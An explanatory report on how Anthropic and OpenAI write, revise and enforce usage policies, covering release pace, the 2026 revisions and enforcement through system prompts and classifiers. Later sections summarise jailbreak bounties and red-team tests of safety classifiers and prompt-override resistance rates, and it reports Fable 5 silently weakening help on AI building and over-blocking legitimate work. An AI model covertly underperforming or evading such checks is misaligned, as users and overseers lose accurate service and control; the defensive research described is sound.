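# Writing AI usage policies while the models keep changing: release speed and public-interest review

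## Usage policies and the pace of model releases

A usage policy, or acceptable use policy, is the set of rules a company publishes on what people may do with its AI models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) identified such policies from 30 developers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both ban some uses outright, such as designing weapons or running scams, and attach conditions to others, such as giving medical advice.

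The two companies revise these rules roughly once a year but release models much more often. Anthropic alone released 15 in the 14 months to November 2026. This pace raises the questions of whether the rules can keep up with what the models can do and who besides the seller examines a new model before the public gets it.

### Four documents that govern a model

A usage policy binds the customer, who can lose access for breaking it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version in force since November 12, 2026, covers anyone who submits inputs, whether a person typing into the Claude app, a business that builds on the API (the connection through which other software sends requests to a model), or one of that business's own users. Usage policies apply to users through the terms of service or the model's licence. Klyman describes them as legally binding and points out that developers choose the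 prohibited uses themselves.

A behaviour specification describes how the model itself should act. Company staff write it and train the model to follow it. It covers matters such as when to decline a request and what to do when a business's instructions conflict with a user's wishes. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and revised it several times in 2025. Anthropic calls its specification a constitution; it ran to about 2,700 words in 2023 and 23,000 in 2026. A behaviour specification is a training target, not a contract, and a model can fail to meet it.

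A frontier safety framework is a set of rules that an AI company makes for itself. The company lists the severe risks for which it will test its strongest models, such as help with biological weapons, and commits to specific protections once a model reaches a given level of ability. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Each company can amend the rules it has to follow, and both have since done so.

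A system card is a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It is not binding, and the company writes a new one for each major release. In the card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, Anthropic reported five tests of hacking ability and outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic found the model stronger than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but weaker than Mythos 5, then its most capable model, and set the safeguards accordingly. A system card is therefore as new as its model, while the usage policy for that model may be more than a year older.

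### One model from training to monitoring

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, went through the usual steps, and rather more happened to it afterwards than usual.

After training a model, a company tests it before releasing it to the public. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company had put Fable 5 through internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming (its own staff trying to make the model do harm) and adversarial testing by outsiders (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Employees may already be working with a model at this stage. When Anthropic launched a successor, Fable 5.2, it said the new model had helped its engineers with software migrations during prerelease testing.

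The company then chooses safeguards. Anthropic judged that people could misuse Fable 5's hacking skills to cause serious damage, so it built the product to send certain requests to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8. According to Axios, these included some requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Penn called the settings deliberately conservative and expected them to catch some legitimate scientific and security work. Customers with restricted access got the same underlying model under another name, Mythos 5, with fewer of these safeguards.

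Sign-off is the decision, under the frontier safety framework, that the tests and safeguards together are good enough for release. After release, the company monitors for misuse and adjusts.

Anthropic began adjusting Fable 5 almost as soon as it was released. It had made the model give weaker help on building highly capable AI, without telling the user. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic quickly changed the restriction so that users get a notice. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, then Anthropic's best available to the public, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to its *Release notes*. Its usage policy, in place since September 2025, did not change during those three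 weeks.

### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, uses the term "pacing problem" to describe technology changing faster than the law and ethical oversight that should govern it. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, Marchant gave two reasons for the problem. Lawmakers write statutes for existing technology, and the statutes stay the same as the technology changes. Legislatures, agencies and courts have also become slower to adjust. Marchant has since written extensively about "soft law", meaning codes, standards and guidelines that don't have to pass through a legislature.

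Usage policies should be the fastest kind of soft law to change, because a company can revise one without a vote or public consultation. If slow procedure were the only reason rules lag behind models, usage policies would keep pace with model releases. Whether they do can be checked by counting policy updates and model releases.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, gives the effective dates of the five versions listed in the history of Anthropic's usage policy. The table compares these dates with the company's model launches, most of which appear in its *Release notes* and *Claude Platform release notes*. The table counts each generally released model once, including the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, and excludes the restricted Mythos models.

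| Policy text effective | Days in force | New models | Days per model | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 15, 2023 | 265 | 4 | 66 | Claude 2.1; Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku |
| June 6, 2024 | 20 | 1 | 20 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| June 26, 2024 | 446 | 6 | 74 | Upgraded 3.5 Sonnet, 3.5 Haiku, 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 |
| September 15, 2025 | 423 | 15 | 28 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 |
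| November 12, 2026 | in force | too early to count | – | – |

The June 26, 2024 and September 2025 versions of the policy lasted 15 and 14 months, while the pace of model releases rose from one every 74 days to one every 28. Anthropic writes in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that it updates the policy each year, but both versions lasted somewhat longer than that. It gave customers 35 days' notice of the newest version, publishing it on October 8, so at the current rate a new model can be expected before the new rules take effect.

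The list of five may also be missing earlier entries. The September 2023 text, Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), is labeled "Version 1.4", which suggests that the company wrote several drafts or versions before it.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) end with a changelog that goes back to February 2021. Nine of its 14 entries date from before the launch of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The other five cover the four years since, at intervals of nine to thirteen months. The latest is dated October 21, 2026, with an effective date of November 20. OpenAI therefore revised its rules more often when it had far fewer users. Some of the early entries are very small, though (one clarifies that tweet generators are not allowed), and the company was then still approving customers' applications case by case. In November 2022 it stopped requiring developers to register their applications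 and turned to monitoring instead.

A matching count of OpenAI's models would depend heavily on what counts as a model. GPT-4.1, for instance, was released in three sizes on the same day in April 2025, and the company also sells specialised versions such as GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. The policy intervals alone show that OpenAI, too, now revises its policies about once a year.

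### What the count leaves out

Safeguards and rules can change between versions of a usage policy. Anthropic sets filters separately for each model. When it launched Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it found the model somewhat better at hacking tasks than the previous one, so it turned on real-time cyber safeguards by default, copying those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic can also edit documents linked from the usage policy, including a support article on products for minors and a separate policy for software in its directories, without issuing a new version of the main text.

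Enforcement also changes quietly. On October 20, 2026, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a business identify the end customer behind each request. Anthropic can then ban one customer where it might previously have banned the whole business. This is a large change in the consequences of breaking a rule, and Anthropic announced it in a list of technical updates.

There is also a reasonable argument that usage policies should change slowly. A ban on writing malware does not need rewriting when a new model gets better at writing it. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 changes only clarify existing rules. Businesses that have built products on Claude also want to know that those products will still be allowed next month. On this view, the policy should stay stable while developers update the filters to keep up with new models.

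This argument holds for many of the prohibitions, but less well when a model starts doing a new kind of task. Anthropic says it revised the policy in 2026 because Claude had taken on longer, more independent work and the old text needed examples to show how the rules applied. The revision also added controls for hardware that Claude operates without a person approving each action. These controls cover who must be able to stop the machine, which customers would not have learned from a better filter.

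The table also misses new uses of this kind because they often come with features rather than models. Between January and October 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, which carries out office tasks on a user's files, let Claude operate people's computers through Cowork, let Claude send email through Microsoft 365, and opened a preview of Duet, a "proactive agent". None of these adds to the count of 15, but each arguably raises more questions about permitted use than a cheaper Haiku does.

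### Why rules that are easy to change still change late

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can control it cheaply but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that controlling it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the motor car. An early British royal commission thought its most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

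The half about foresight applies well to usage policies. Anthropic wrote its 2026 section on deceptive campaigns after a year of watching state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company says it already prohibited this, in rules scattered over several sections. It needed the cases to see that the rules belonged together. Policy staff can guess at misuse before a launch, and red-teamers can test for it, but some of the next policy has to be based on how people misused the last model.

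The half about entrenchment fits less well, at least for models that run on the company's own servers. Nobody could withdraw the motor car, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all its customers three days after launch and restored it 19 days later, though doing so was costly and annoyed people. A company cannot withdraw an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the copies are on other people's machines. For a hosted model, customers' reliance is probably harder to undo than the release itself. Once businesses have arranged their work around a capability, withdrawing it breaks their products, and a company that depends on their fees will hesitate to do so.

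### When the rule-writer is also the seller

Marchant and Collingridge both had in mind a government trying to control somebody else's technology. An AI company that writes a usage policy, however, earns money from the use it regulates.

Having AI companies set and enforce their own usage policies has advantages. A regulator would have to ask for evidence of misuse, whereas Anthropic can see it in its own systems. The company can act the same day, and it has reason to, since a scandal or a lawsuit would hurt it. Commercial pressure can also correct rules so strict that they block legitimate work. OpenAI gives this as one of its two purposes in revising its rules; the other is to protect users better.

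A company that writes its own usage policy decides what counts as harm, and the policy can end up protecting the company's own interests. *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) clarifies OpenAI's ban on using its models to train substitutes for them. OpenAI's stated reason is safety, since training on a model's outputs can pass on its abilities without the safeguards. That argument is reasonable, but a company that only wanted to keep out competitors would want the same rule, and outsiders can't tell how much weight each motive had. OpenAI also handles the appeals of users who think it has enforced a rule wrongly.

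The other difference is that a legislature cannot control the pace of technology, while Anthropic and OpenAI decide when their new models and usage policies take effect and could make one wait for the other. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, under its September 2025 policy, and the new policy took effect on November 12. The three-day gap hardly matters, and customers had been able to read the new text for a month. A company that held back every model until its usage policy had caught up might have to wait much longer while its competitors sold theirs.

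## How a usage policy is written and revised

Anthropic and OpenAI write their usage policies in-house. They publish the finished text and a short announcement of what has changed, so most public knowledge of the drafting comes from those announcements and a few company accounts of how their teams work.

### What goes into a draft

Anthropic's Safeguards team writes and revises the company's usage policy. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the team also enforces the policy, and it includes policy specialists, engineers, data scientists and investigators. Its policy writers should therefore find out fairly soon if a rule is unworkable.

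Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) lists what the company weighs in a revision: how people use the models, changes in the law, what the models can do, and how well its tools detect misuse. Detection matters because a company that can't tell a deceptive political campaign from an honest one has to ban both or allow both. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) adds user feedback and the company's enforcement priorities.

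Investigators supply the most detailed material. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat intelligence report published on September 10, describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas of harm, including hacking, influence operations, surveillance and fraud. Four weeks later, Anthropic named the report as a source for its new usage policy. The new rules took effect about eleven months after the earliest of these cases, although Anthropic did not need them to act against the people involved.

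In a statement carried by WDBO, a Florida radio station, Anthropic described these cases as the most notable and novel misuse it had found, rather than typical misuse. Rules based on them will probably cover spies and arms designers in more detail than ordinary careless customers.

Anthropic also works with outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism, child safety and mental health. They identify worrying uses and write difficult prompts to test whether the model's answers stay within the policy. The company calls this policy vulnerability testing and uses the results to change its rules, training and detection systems.

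To compare harms, the team uses a framework that Anthropic published in 2025. It distinguishes physical, psychological, economic and societal harms, and harms to people's autonomy. Staff then consider how likely each harm is, how many people it would affect and how long it would last. The framework has no formula for scoring the answers, so two reasonable people could use it and rank the same harms differently. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic tells customers who connect Claude to machinery to do a similar exercise, working out what could go wrong, whom it could hurt and how much control they would keep.

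Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 announcements present the policy text as finished and do not name who approved it. Customers then get about a month to adapt. Anthropic gave 27 days' notice in 2024, 31 in 2025 and 35 in 2026, and OpenAI gave 30 for its October 2026 text. Anthropic also emails customers when the policy changes.

### The October 2026 revision

Anthropic published its latest policy on October 8, 2026, and described most of the changes as clarifications. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German product teams, that once a rule is explicit, a client or the company's own lawyers can hold a team to it. Some of the changes go beyond clarification.

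| Change | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New section on deceptive campaigns | Fake accounts and news sites run with Claude | Mostly clearer, tighter in places |
| End of the ban on personalised vote targeting | A narrowing of the political rules that began with users' complaints | Looser |
| Weapons software named | Users writing software for missiles, drones and other arms | Clearer, perhaps tighter |
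| Surveillance rules expanded | Government-linked cases in Mali, China and Iran | Tighter, with stated exceptions |
| Controls on hardware | Claude operating machines without approval of each action | Tighter |
| High-risk list rebuilt | Anthropic's wish to clarify its requirements | Clearer, tighter for some and looser for others |
| Automated news off the high-risk list | Probably the new focus on advice and decisions about individuals | Looser |
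| Ban on abusing models | Anthropic's work on model welfare | Tighter |

Much of the section on deceptive campaigns is old. Anthropic already banned misleading reviews and coordinated fake activity before June 2024. Rijo singles out one part as new, which forbids using Claude to manipulate the sources that search engines and AI systems draw their answers from. For example, a company might set up ten websites that look independent and all praise its product, so that a chatbot asked for a recommendation finds ten sources in agreement. The policy also covers people who build or sell the tools for a deceptive campaign without running one themselves.

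Anthropic only partly succeeded in bringing scattered rules together. Rules against impersonation still appear in the disinformation and elections sections as well as in the new section. Only the disinformation section explicitly exempts parody and satire.

The threat report described people using Claude to write software for firearms, missiles, armed drones and bombs, including some for targeting and control, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic's June 2024 ban on producing, modifying or designing weapons did not mention software, so a programmer could have argued that targeting code is not a weapon. The new text names targeting and fire control, and separately forbids mounting weapons on drones or vehicles. Anthropic had already blocked these users under the previous policy, so the new wording probably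 matters more to people trying to follow the rules.

Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes the surveillance cases behind this change. In Mali, one consultant working for the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that collected data from the country's mobile operators and compiled dossiers on people. In China, a religious affairs intelligence office had replaced many teams of analysts with one office and an AI assistant that together produced thousands of investigations a month.

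The June 2024 policy banned tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent. The 2026 version adds online activities and associations to that list. It also covers analysing data that somebody has already collected, which is roughly what the consultant in Mali was doing, and forbids improving surveillance tools. It exempts fraud checks on financial accounts, journalism, anonymised analysis and legal research by police, provided none of these serves a prohibited purpose.

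Anthropic's rules for police show how hard a usage policy is to get right. In 2024 Anthropic banned official law enforcement uses except for office work and certain analysis, including searches for missing persons. A year later it rewrote the passage because users found the exceptions confusing, and said that the permitted uses had not changed. The 2026 policy forbids tracking people without their consent, which a missing person can't give, and does not list missing persons among the exceptions. A police force that relied on the 2024 exception might reasonably ask Anthropic whether it still applies.

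The hardware controls are the clearest case of a new ability leading to a new rule. They apply when machinery acts on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt someone, for instance by driving through a public place, moving a heavy load or giving a patient a drug. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time. The machine must also stop, or hold a safe state, if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services.

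Limits on speed, force, temperature or dose must come from the equipment itself or from a controller that does not depend on the model. They should still hold if Claude makes a mistake or someone tricks it with hidden instructions. The rule exempts household devices that can cause no more than discomfort or inconvenience, and plans or code that a qualified person reviews before the machine runs them.

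Anthropic has long required human review and disclosure when businesses use Claude for sensitive advice or decisions. The 2024 list of these high-risk uses had seven broad categories, most of them defined as "integrations related to" a subject such as law or insurance. The 2026 list has 11 areas, most of them defined by specific actions such as denying a loan, ranking job applicants or evicting a tenant. It explicitly adds public benefits and immigration status.

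The new list is easier to apply. A website that explained tenancy law in general terms arguably fell within the 2024 category of legal interpretation, but the 2026 policy exempts general information not applied to a person's circumstances. Employers may find the new list stricter. In 2025 Anthropic said the requirements covered consumer-facing outputs, not dealings between businesses. Under the 2026 policy, they depend on whether the advice or decision concerns an individual, so they clearly cover an employer using Claude to set its workers' pay or shifts.

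Anthropic has relaxed the requirements where a mistake is unlikely to hurt the person concerned. An insurer may pay a claim in full without human review, if the law allows it, but a person must review a refusal or a reduced payment. The 2024 text required customers to disclose that they were using Anthropic's services. They must now disclose that they used AI but need not name Claude or Anthropic. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, revised in December 2024, similarly requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously damage people's rights in fields such as employment, healthcare and housing.

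In 2024 the high-risk list included automatically generating content and publishing it for outside readers. That category is gone, probably because the new list covers advice to individuals and decisions about them, and a news article is usually neither. Under this policy, a publisher can now put out machine-written stories without human review, but it still may not spread false information or pretend that a network of its own sites is independent.

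The argument for the old rule was that an unreviewed false story can harm many people. But the rule covered any automatically published text, so a list of football results carried the same label as a medical diagnosis. A narrower rule could have kept human review for stories that accuse a named person of wrongdoing.

The policy now forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Anthropic's models. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (2026) connects the rule to Anthropic's work on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems might have interests that deserve moral weight. Anthropic has not established that Claude can suffer. Since August 2025 Claude has been able to end some abusive conversations, and Anthropic will continue to rely mainly on this for enforcement. The company has not confirmed whether it might also ban repeat offenders.

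Frustration, criticism, dark fiction and research testing are all still allowed. Anthropic has not said how much cruelty counts as sustained.

The revision also now allows Anthropic to act when it suspects a violation, and it names verification programmes through which customers can apply for adjusted safeguards. It keeps an older clause that allows different terms in government contracts.

### How the political rules narrowed

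Anthropic's political rules have changed direction more than any others. Anthropic said in *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) that it had been preparing since July 2023 for how people might use its systems in elections. It already banned campaigning and lobbying, and the June 2024 revision defined both in detail and very broadly. Users could not promote a candidate or an issue, ask for votes or donations, or contact officials to influence legislation. A charity that asked Claude to help it write to a senator about a bill would have broken the rules.

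Anthropic later explained that it had chosen a broad ban because the effects of AI-generated content on elections were unknown. Users complained that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. In August 2025 the company narrowed it to activity that was deceptive or disruptive, or that targeted voters. The September 2025 text still prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", but the 2026 text drops that line.

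Under the elections section, a campaign can now use Claude to write a different honest message for each voter. It can't invent endorsements, use deception or intimidation to discourage people from voting, or send automated messages at scale that hide their artificial origin. The privacy section still restricts profiling people without their consent in order to sell or disclose the profiles, but only when the profiles serve a use the policy prohibits elsewhere. So removing the ban on targeting seems to weaken that restriction too. The surveillance rules could still apply to a campaign that monitored what individual voters do online.

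Campaigns used data to sort voters long before chatbots existed, and a ban on Claude would not stop them from using another model. Tailoring a message to what the reader cares about does not make it false. But writing to each voter separately used to cost too much to do well, and a model removes most of that cost. Deception is also harder to spot when every voter sees a different message and no journalist or opponent sees them all.

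In *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in about 5.75% of US conversations, and elections or voting in 0.51%. Requests that broke the election rules made up about 0.002%, or about five conversations if that is a simple share of the whole sample.

The US figures come from Claude's consumer app. A campaign writing to a million voters would more likely connect its own software to the API, so the low number is weak evidence about targeting. The old ban also stayed in force through the midterms on November 3. The new policy took effect nine days later, so the first large test of the looser rule will come in a later election.

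### OpenAI's rewrites

OpenAI made its usage policy more general on January 10, 2024. Its list of forbidden activities had included "military and warfare" as well as weapons development. The new version dropped the military phrase but kept weapons as an example under a general instruction not to harm oneself or others. An OpenAI spokesperson told the news site The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, since ordinary users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT.

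Replacing a long list with a short principle made the policy easier to remember but made it less clear what was forbidden. A defence ministry that wanted help with routine paperwork could see from the old wording that its work was probably forbidden, but under the new wording somebody had to decide whether the paperwork contributed to harm.

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI replaced its separate rules for different products with a single set. One clause forbids tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. People on social media took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, said this was false and the model's behaviour had not changed. The clause governs what customers do with the answers, and OpenAI's earlier policies had contained similar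 language. Among other changes, the October 2026 revision clarified the ban on training substitute models.

### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers have long argued about when to write a precise rule and when to write a broad standard. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar at Harvard, analyzed the choice in economic terms in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a judge decides much of what a standard requires afterwards. A rule takes more work to write but less to apply, so it is worth writing when the same situation comes up often.

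A popular AI model gets the same kinds of request every day, which favours rules. Rules can also be easier to test. An engineer can check whether a robot arm stops when the connection drops, but there is no similar test for "sustained and needless" cruelty, and two reviewers could easily disagree about the same conversation. However, the situations a policy has to cover change every few models, which favours standards. A 2024 rule against designing weapons did not mention software, and by 2026 Anthropic thought it should.

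Between June 2024 and November 2026, Anthropic made some parts of its usage policy more specific and others more general. It replaced broad high-risk categories with lists of actions, but in the section on fraud it replaced a specific ban on promoting payday and title loans with a reference to "predatory lending". The newer phrase can cover types of loans that don't exist yet, but it leaves honest lenders less sure of what is allowed.

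The policy has grown. In June 2024, the prohibitions that apply to every user filled 68 bullet points in 12 sections. The November 2026 version has 88 in 15. Eight of the 88 concern attacks on computers and networks, which the earlier version covered in two points under privacy. The longer policy is not stricter in every area. The elections section still has five points, but it allows far more than it did in 2024.

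A company can put a general rule in its usage policy and the examples in a separate document. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy*, a help article, lists things customers must not use agents to do, such as manipulate online polls or flood emergency services with spam. Agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves, and what they can do changes quickly. Anthropic can add an example to the article the day it learns of a new abuse. But help articles are not among the documents whose updates Anthropic promises to announce by email, so a customer who reads only the policy and the emails could miss the most useful guidance.

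### How much policies differ between companies

In a 2024 study of 30 developers' usage policies from the industry's first years, Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions on use. Some barred competitors or whole industries from using the models. The number and type of restrictions varied widely between developers, and Klyman warned that this variation could cause trouble for businesses that build on several models, since a product one developer allows may break another's rules.

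The study also found that developers rarely explained how they enforced their policies. Strict enforcement could shut out researchers who needed to test models for the harms the policies forbade.

The texts Klyman studied are now out of date, so the count of 127 applies only to 2024. Since then, Anthropic has removed its ban on campaigning and OpenAI has merged its separate rules.

### Asking the public

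Both companies have tried to involve outsiders, but those exercises dealt with how models should behave rather than what users may do.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution for a model. The participants used Polis, an online tool, to propose 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a list of principles. About half of the ideas in the list overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, and the list put more weight on impartiality and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities.

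The team then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reported that the two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and that the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. Anthropic later added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3. The change was real but modest for so much voting, and the sample was entirely American, although Claude also had users in other countries.

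In 2025, OpenAI had more than 1,000 people from several countries rank possible answers to contested questions, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec. The rankings and the Spec mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages of the Spec and left others alone. Ranking answers is easier for most people than drafting principles, but it limits them to the questions the company has chosen, and OpenAI still decided which disagreements to act on.

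Much of the outside pressure on usage policies comes from customers. Their complaints helped end Anthropic's broad ban on political content, so complaining can work for people who want to do more with a model. It works less well for people who never use Claude but are affected by how others use it, such as the people in the Malian dossiers. They may not know that Claude was involved, and they can't cancel a subscription in protest.

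## How a written rule is put into effect on a running model

Publishing a new usage policy does not change how a model behaves. To put a rule into effect, a company can write it into the instructions the model receives before each conversation, give it to a second model that checks the main one, train the checking model on examples of the rule, or retrain the main model. Editing the instructions can take minutes. Retraining the main model probably takes weeks or months, and customers usually get the retrained model with the next release. Companies tend to combine several methods because each fails in a different way.

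### The system prompt

A system prompt is text that a model receives before the user's first message. It can set a tone, describe a product or forbid a topic. To add a rule, staff write a sentence or two, try it on test conversations and add it to the live prompt. Every conversation that starts afterwards includes the new text, and staff can remove it just as quickly if it causes problems.

A model may not follow a rule written in its system prompt. The system prompt and the user's messages reach the model as one long text, and the model has to give the system prompt priority when the two conflict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) measured how often some of its open-weight models did so. In one test, the system message told the model not to produce a certain phrase, and a user tried to trick it into producing the phrase.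 The larger of the two gpt-oss models resisted in 91% of cases and the smaller in 79%. Both protected a password in about 95% of cases or more. When the user tried to make the model say "access granted" without meeting a secret condition, they resisted in only 78% and 64% of cases, respectively.

These are small models from 2025, and the test messages were attempts to break the rule, so a current product with ordinary users should do much better. But a popular product also has many users who try to break its rules. It therefore makes sense to put a new rule in the system prompt on its first day, but not to leave a rule about weapons there.

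### Classifiers that read the policy

A classifier is a model that labels a message or an answer as allowed or not allowed. Traditionally, people label thousands of examples according to a policy, then train the classifier on those examples, not on the policy's text. When the policy changes, they have to revise the labels and retrain the classifier.

Language models can apply a policy directly from its text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models that take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and return a verdict. Developers can change a rule by editing the text. The models use the same approach as Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding judgements that matched those of human experts.

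With Safety Reasoner, OpenAI can change a policy in production in less time than it would need to retrain a classifier. When it launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. This took up to 16% of total computing in some launches in 2025. To save money, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out conversations about subjects such as biology or self-harm and has Safety Reasoner review only those.

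OpenAI tested the models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label matched the experts'. On this harsh test, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. On two public datasets, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored about 80% on a measure that accounts for both missed violations and false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

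Accuracy also depends on how the policy is worded. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) used 2,115 playlist requests from a set they had built with moderators from a large music platform. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify requests as harmless or as one of five kinds of violation, such as hate or self-harm. They rewrote the policy in several styles while keeping its meaning almost the same. Accuracy was highest with bullet points and clear sections, and lowest with long-winded descriptions.

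Two of the policy versions, one with different punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, scored almost the same overall (78.9% and 79.0%) but led the model to different decisions on some of the same requests. A company that switched between them and checked only the overall score would have missed that some users were newly blocked. In a separate test, adding facts and examples to the policy raised average accuracy, though the gain varied by category. The best policy text for a classifier therefore seems to be detailed but not wordy.

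Stronger models may be less sensitive to wording than GPT-4o-mini was, but researchers still treat this sensitivity as a problem. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that policy prompts are too unstable to rely on without thorough testing, and that people are tempted to do so anyway because the prompts seem easy to use. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes storing past decisions instead. The system finds the stored cases most similar to a new item and classifies the item by a vote of their labels. To change the policy, staff relabel the old cases.

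A classifier that reads the policy can also explain its decisions, which should help a user who wants to appeal. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had models quote the exact lines of the policy behind each decision. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning of its gpt-oss-safeguard models can include invented material, including rules not in the policy, so somebody would have to check the quotations against the text.

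Outsiders also have trouble telling when such a rule has changed. A classifier's prompt need not match the published policy, and staff can edit it without setting an effective date or giving customers a month's notice. Palla and colleagues recommend logging every change to the prompt and the reason for it, as programmers do with code. An auditor could then find out when enforcement changed even though the usage policy had stayed the same.

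### Classifiers trained on examples of the rule

Anthropic trains dedicated classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It starts with a list of rules that it calls a constitution, which is separate from the one that describes Claude's behaviour. The list covers both allowed and forbidden content. For example, it allows a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the allowed categories were essential for keeping the classifiers from blocking too much.

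In the method that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes, a model writes many imaginary requests and answers for each category on a written list. Engineers have these translated into other languages and rewritten in the style of known attacks, add harmless requests from a contractor, and train the classifiers on the result. To cover a new danger, they edit the list, generate new examples, and train and test the classifiers again. Anthropic calls this rapid, but it must be slower than editing a prompt.

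Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single method of attack to get the model it guarded to answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

The company then tested an improved version against 10,000 machine-written attacks. The classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and Claude's refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

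In a public trial of Anthropic's classifiers in February 2025, nobody got past them on all eight questions in the first five days. Four of the 339 participants did so in the last two days, one of them using a single method for every question. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the trial. In normal use, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and retrained the classifiers, so how quickly it notices new attacks matters as well as how many it blocks at first.

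In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the computation the system needs by using a probe. The probe takes the numbers Claude computes internally as it writes, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This adds almost no computation because Claude has to compute those numbers anyway. The team also averaged the scores over neighbouring words so that one odd word would not cause the exchange to be flagged.

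If the probe's probability is high enough, a larger classifier reads both sides of the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

The table compares this system with the older design and two intermediate ones. A serious breach is an attack that extracted detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

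| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

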